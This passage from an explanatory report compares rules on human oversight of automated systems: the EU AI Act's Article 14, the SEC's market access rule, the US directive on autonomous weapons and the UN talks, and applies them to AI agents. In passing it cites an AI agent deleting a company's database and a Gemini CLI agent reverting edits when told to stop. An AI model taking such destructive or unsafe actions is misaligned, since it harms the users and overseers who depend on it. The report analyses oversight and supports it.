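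*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined public reports on 50 agent systems, 38 in everyday use and 12 from research. It found some form of rollback or undo in 34 of the 38 everyday systems, but only two had any form of compensation, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a payment. Six of the 12 research systems had compensation, but there were no public reports of anyone operating 11 of those 12. People who use agents to edit files can therefore often go back to an earlier version, but they will usually have to arrange cancellations and refunds themselves.

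## What laws and standards require

Some laws and official policies already require a particular form of oversight. Their texts are good evidence of what regulators decided, and often of why, but they don't show whether people follow the rules or whether the rules prevent harm.

### Supervision under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has special requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Article 14 deals with human oversight. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

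- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The general oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly call for supervision. A company could meet them with an approval gate, but none of them requires the system to wait for approval. The power to reverse an output helps when a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, but not when an agent has sent a payment that nobody can recall. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a person to react. It does require measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which a regulator might read as requiring a gate where nobody could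 stop the system in time.

Stopping in a "safe state" requires more than halting. The Gemini CLI agent that reverted its edits after a user typed "STOP" obeyed the command, but arguably did not do so safely.

Article 14's duty on automation bias is modest because it covers only awareness of the bias. In experiments by Skitka and colleagues, training people about the bias did not reduce omission errors, which are the typical failure of supervision, so awareness is likely to help least there. It may help more with systems that advise people on decisions, which Article 14 singles out.

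None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The amendment also stops the Act from applying directly to machinery, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains, and lets the European Commission add requirements under the separate Machinery Regulation instead.

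The delay gives a committee time to finish its technical standards, according to the Data Protection Report (2026). Regulators will presume that a company following the published standards complies with the Act. The standards may therefore settle practical questions that Article 14 leaves open, such as how quickly a stop button has to work.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. An organisation may take "no action or decision" based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This is an approval gate on using a match, not on producing one, so the software can run without waiting, but the organisation cannot turn somebody away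 because of a match before they have confirmed it.

Article 14's requirement that two people check separately is valuable, since Skitka and colleagues found that crews working side by side did no better than people working alone. But the article does not require the two people to use different evidence. If both compare the same blurred image with the same photograph, they may well make the same mistake.

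The requirement also has a large exception for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which applies where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The exception has a practical reason, since a second qualified person may be hard to find at a border post at night. But these authorities are probably among the main users of such systems, and their mistakes can deprive someone of their freedom.

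### Automatic limits on stock orders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires checks on stock orders before they are executed. Under its market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* and adopted in November 2010, brokers must have controls designed to stop orders that exceed "pre-set credit or capital thresholds" or that "appear to be erroneous". The controls must work on a "pre-trade, automated basis", according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site.

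Before the rule, some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's identity, without screening them first. The SEC cites an estimate that this "naked" access accounted for 38% of average daily trading volume in US stocks. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them, and some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

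The SEC gave an example of why monitoring after the trade was not enough. An algorithm could place 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned and repeatedly ordered 300 shares at $20, and staff took two minutes to notice, it would have sent

1,000 × 120 = 120,000 orders, worth 120,000 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

Exchanges can cancel some obviously mistaken trades, but only after they have begun to cause harm. In September 2008, erroneous orders from one firm reportedly drove Google's shares down by up to 93%. The SEC concluded that controls not applied before the trade were "inadequate to effectively address the risks".

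Human approval would not have worked either. Yan measured eight seconds per decision, so one person would need more than two hours to approve or reject the orders from a single second.

The SEC also requires monitoring. Surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after each trade. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. With limited exceptions, the broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, so a customer who wants faster trading cannot switch them off. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway for AI agents has a similar purpose and runs on a machine the agent cannot control.

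The rule has two limits. Brokers set their own thresholds, and a harmful order that stays below all of them goes through. A firm can also fail to comply, as the SEC found Knight Capital had done.

### Approving a weapon but not each strike

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets American policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require anyone to approve each strike, and the directive allows weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

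A weapon that selects its own targets needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before the military puts it into use. They consider its design, testing and legality, and the training for its expected use. They do not approve particular targets, just as an engineer who clicks "allow this agent to manage storage" in the morning does not approve each action the agent later takes. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected do not need this senior review.

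Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review. The main exception is for weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, provided the weapons target equipment, such as missiles, and not people. An operator must supervise them and be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The exception makes sense for a heavy missile attack, but it also seems to cover the kind of system that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

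Two less prominent requirements may do more for oversight than the phrase about judgment. First, a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get "additional operator input before continuing", so it stops if the operator does not respond. Second, the display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, which is the kind of information Olson and Sarter's pilots lacked.

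Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department of Defense for reusing the "appropriate levels" wording from its 2012 directive without resolving the ambiguity. The argument for such wording is that one fixed rule would suit neither a ship under missile attack nor a drone searching a city for hours, but leaving the standard undefined makes it hard to prove that a weapon violates it.

A draft defence bill that a Senate committee completed in June 2026 would write the phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would also have to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. These additions still amount to supervision, but the draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

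### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments have also discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for over a decade, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026, they agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. They did not commit to making it binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

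Negotiators can build on a report that a United Nations expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September, after three years of work. However, agreement on general language may hide disagreement about what a person has to do. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to preserve "meaningful human control". Earlier in the talks, one delegation wanted to prohibit weapons that do not allow such control, according to Reaching Critical Will, which reports on disarmament negotiations. Meaningful control could require approval of every strike, but it could also mean the power to abort an attack, or limits on where and how long a weapon may operate. A treaty that used the phrase without choosing among these would have the same weakness as the American directive.

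### Should the law require approval?

One argument for mandatory approval is that organisations may count only their own losses. Suppose a wrong deletion would cost a company $1,000 and its customers another $4,000. In the cost example, an approval gate saves money only if a wrong action would cost more than about $1,400. The company would therefore save money by leaving out the gate, even though the total loss of $5,000 justifies one. The SEC similarly pointed out that one broker's error can harm other firms and the whole market.

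A duty to get approval is easier to enforce than a duty to allow "appropriate" judgment, because an inspector can check a log to see whether a named person approved the action beforehand. This matters to governments that fear weapons will kill without anyone being accountable.

Mandatory approval causes delay, which is a decisive objection in missile defence and fast trading but a much weaker one for deleting a database. Careless approval is a broader problem, because a law can require a person to approve an action but can't ensure that they pay attention. Anthropic's paid testers refused few of the planted dangerous commands. Mandatory approval could also shift blame onto a person with little control, since the organisation that designed the system could cite that person's approval in its defence.

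These objections count most against a rule that covers everything. The case for mandatory approval is much stronger for a short list of irreversible actions that can wait, especially if the law also specifies what the approver must see. Better information more than halved unsafe approvals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, so regulating what a request contains could matter as much as requiring the request.

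### Finding out whether the rules work

Article 14 does not yet apply, so its legal force cannot have prevented any accidents. Researchers cannot compare results from before and after it applies until 2028 at the earliest.

The market access rule has been in force long enough to study its effects, and some exchanges publish searchable records of the mistaken trades they cancel. A fall in cancellations after the rule took effect would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because in 2010 regulators and exchanges also introduced automatic pauses in trading individual stocks and clarified when exchanges could cancel trades. Either change could alter the number of cancellations even if brokers' checks did not improve.

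For weapons, the Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Accident investigations do not include near misses. People would need to be confident that reporting one would not end their careers. The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

### What the rules mean for AI agents

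Regulators wrote these three sets of rules without today's general-purpose agents in mind, so the requirements depend on what an agent does rather than on whether its actions can be undone.

| What the agent does | Which of the rules applies | What must happen before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a software company's storage volume | Usually none | Nothing |
| Rejects job applicants in the EU | Article 14, from December 2027 | No approval, but a person must be able to override or stop the agent |
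| Sends orders to a US stock exchange through a broker | Market access rule | Each order must pass automatic limits |
| Selects and attacks targets for the US military | Directive 3000.09 | Usually senior approval of the weapon, but not of the attack |
| Attacks computer networks for the US military | None, because the directive excludes cyberspace | Nothing |

The AI agent's deletion of PocketOS's database would probably not have broken any of these rules, even if Article 14 had already applied. The deletion was irreversible for the company, but routine storage work is not a high-risk use under the AI Act.

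The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closer than Article 14 of the EU AI Act to requiring an approval gate for an irreversible action. It calls for a pause, structured information and a recorded decision, which covers both when approval happens and what the approver sees. Article 14 leaves these details largely to companies and standards committees. But the Consensus sets research priorities, and companies are not legally required to follow it.
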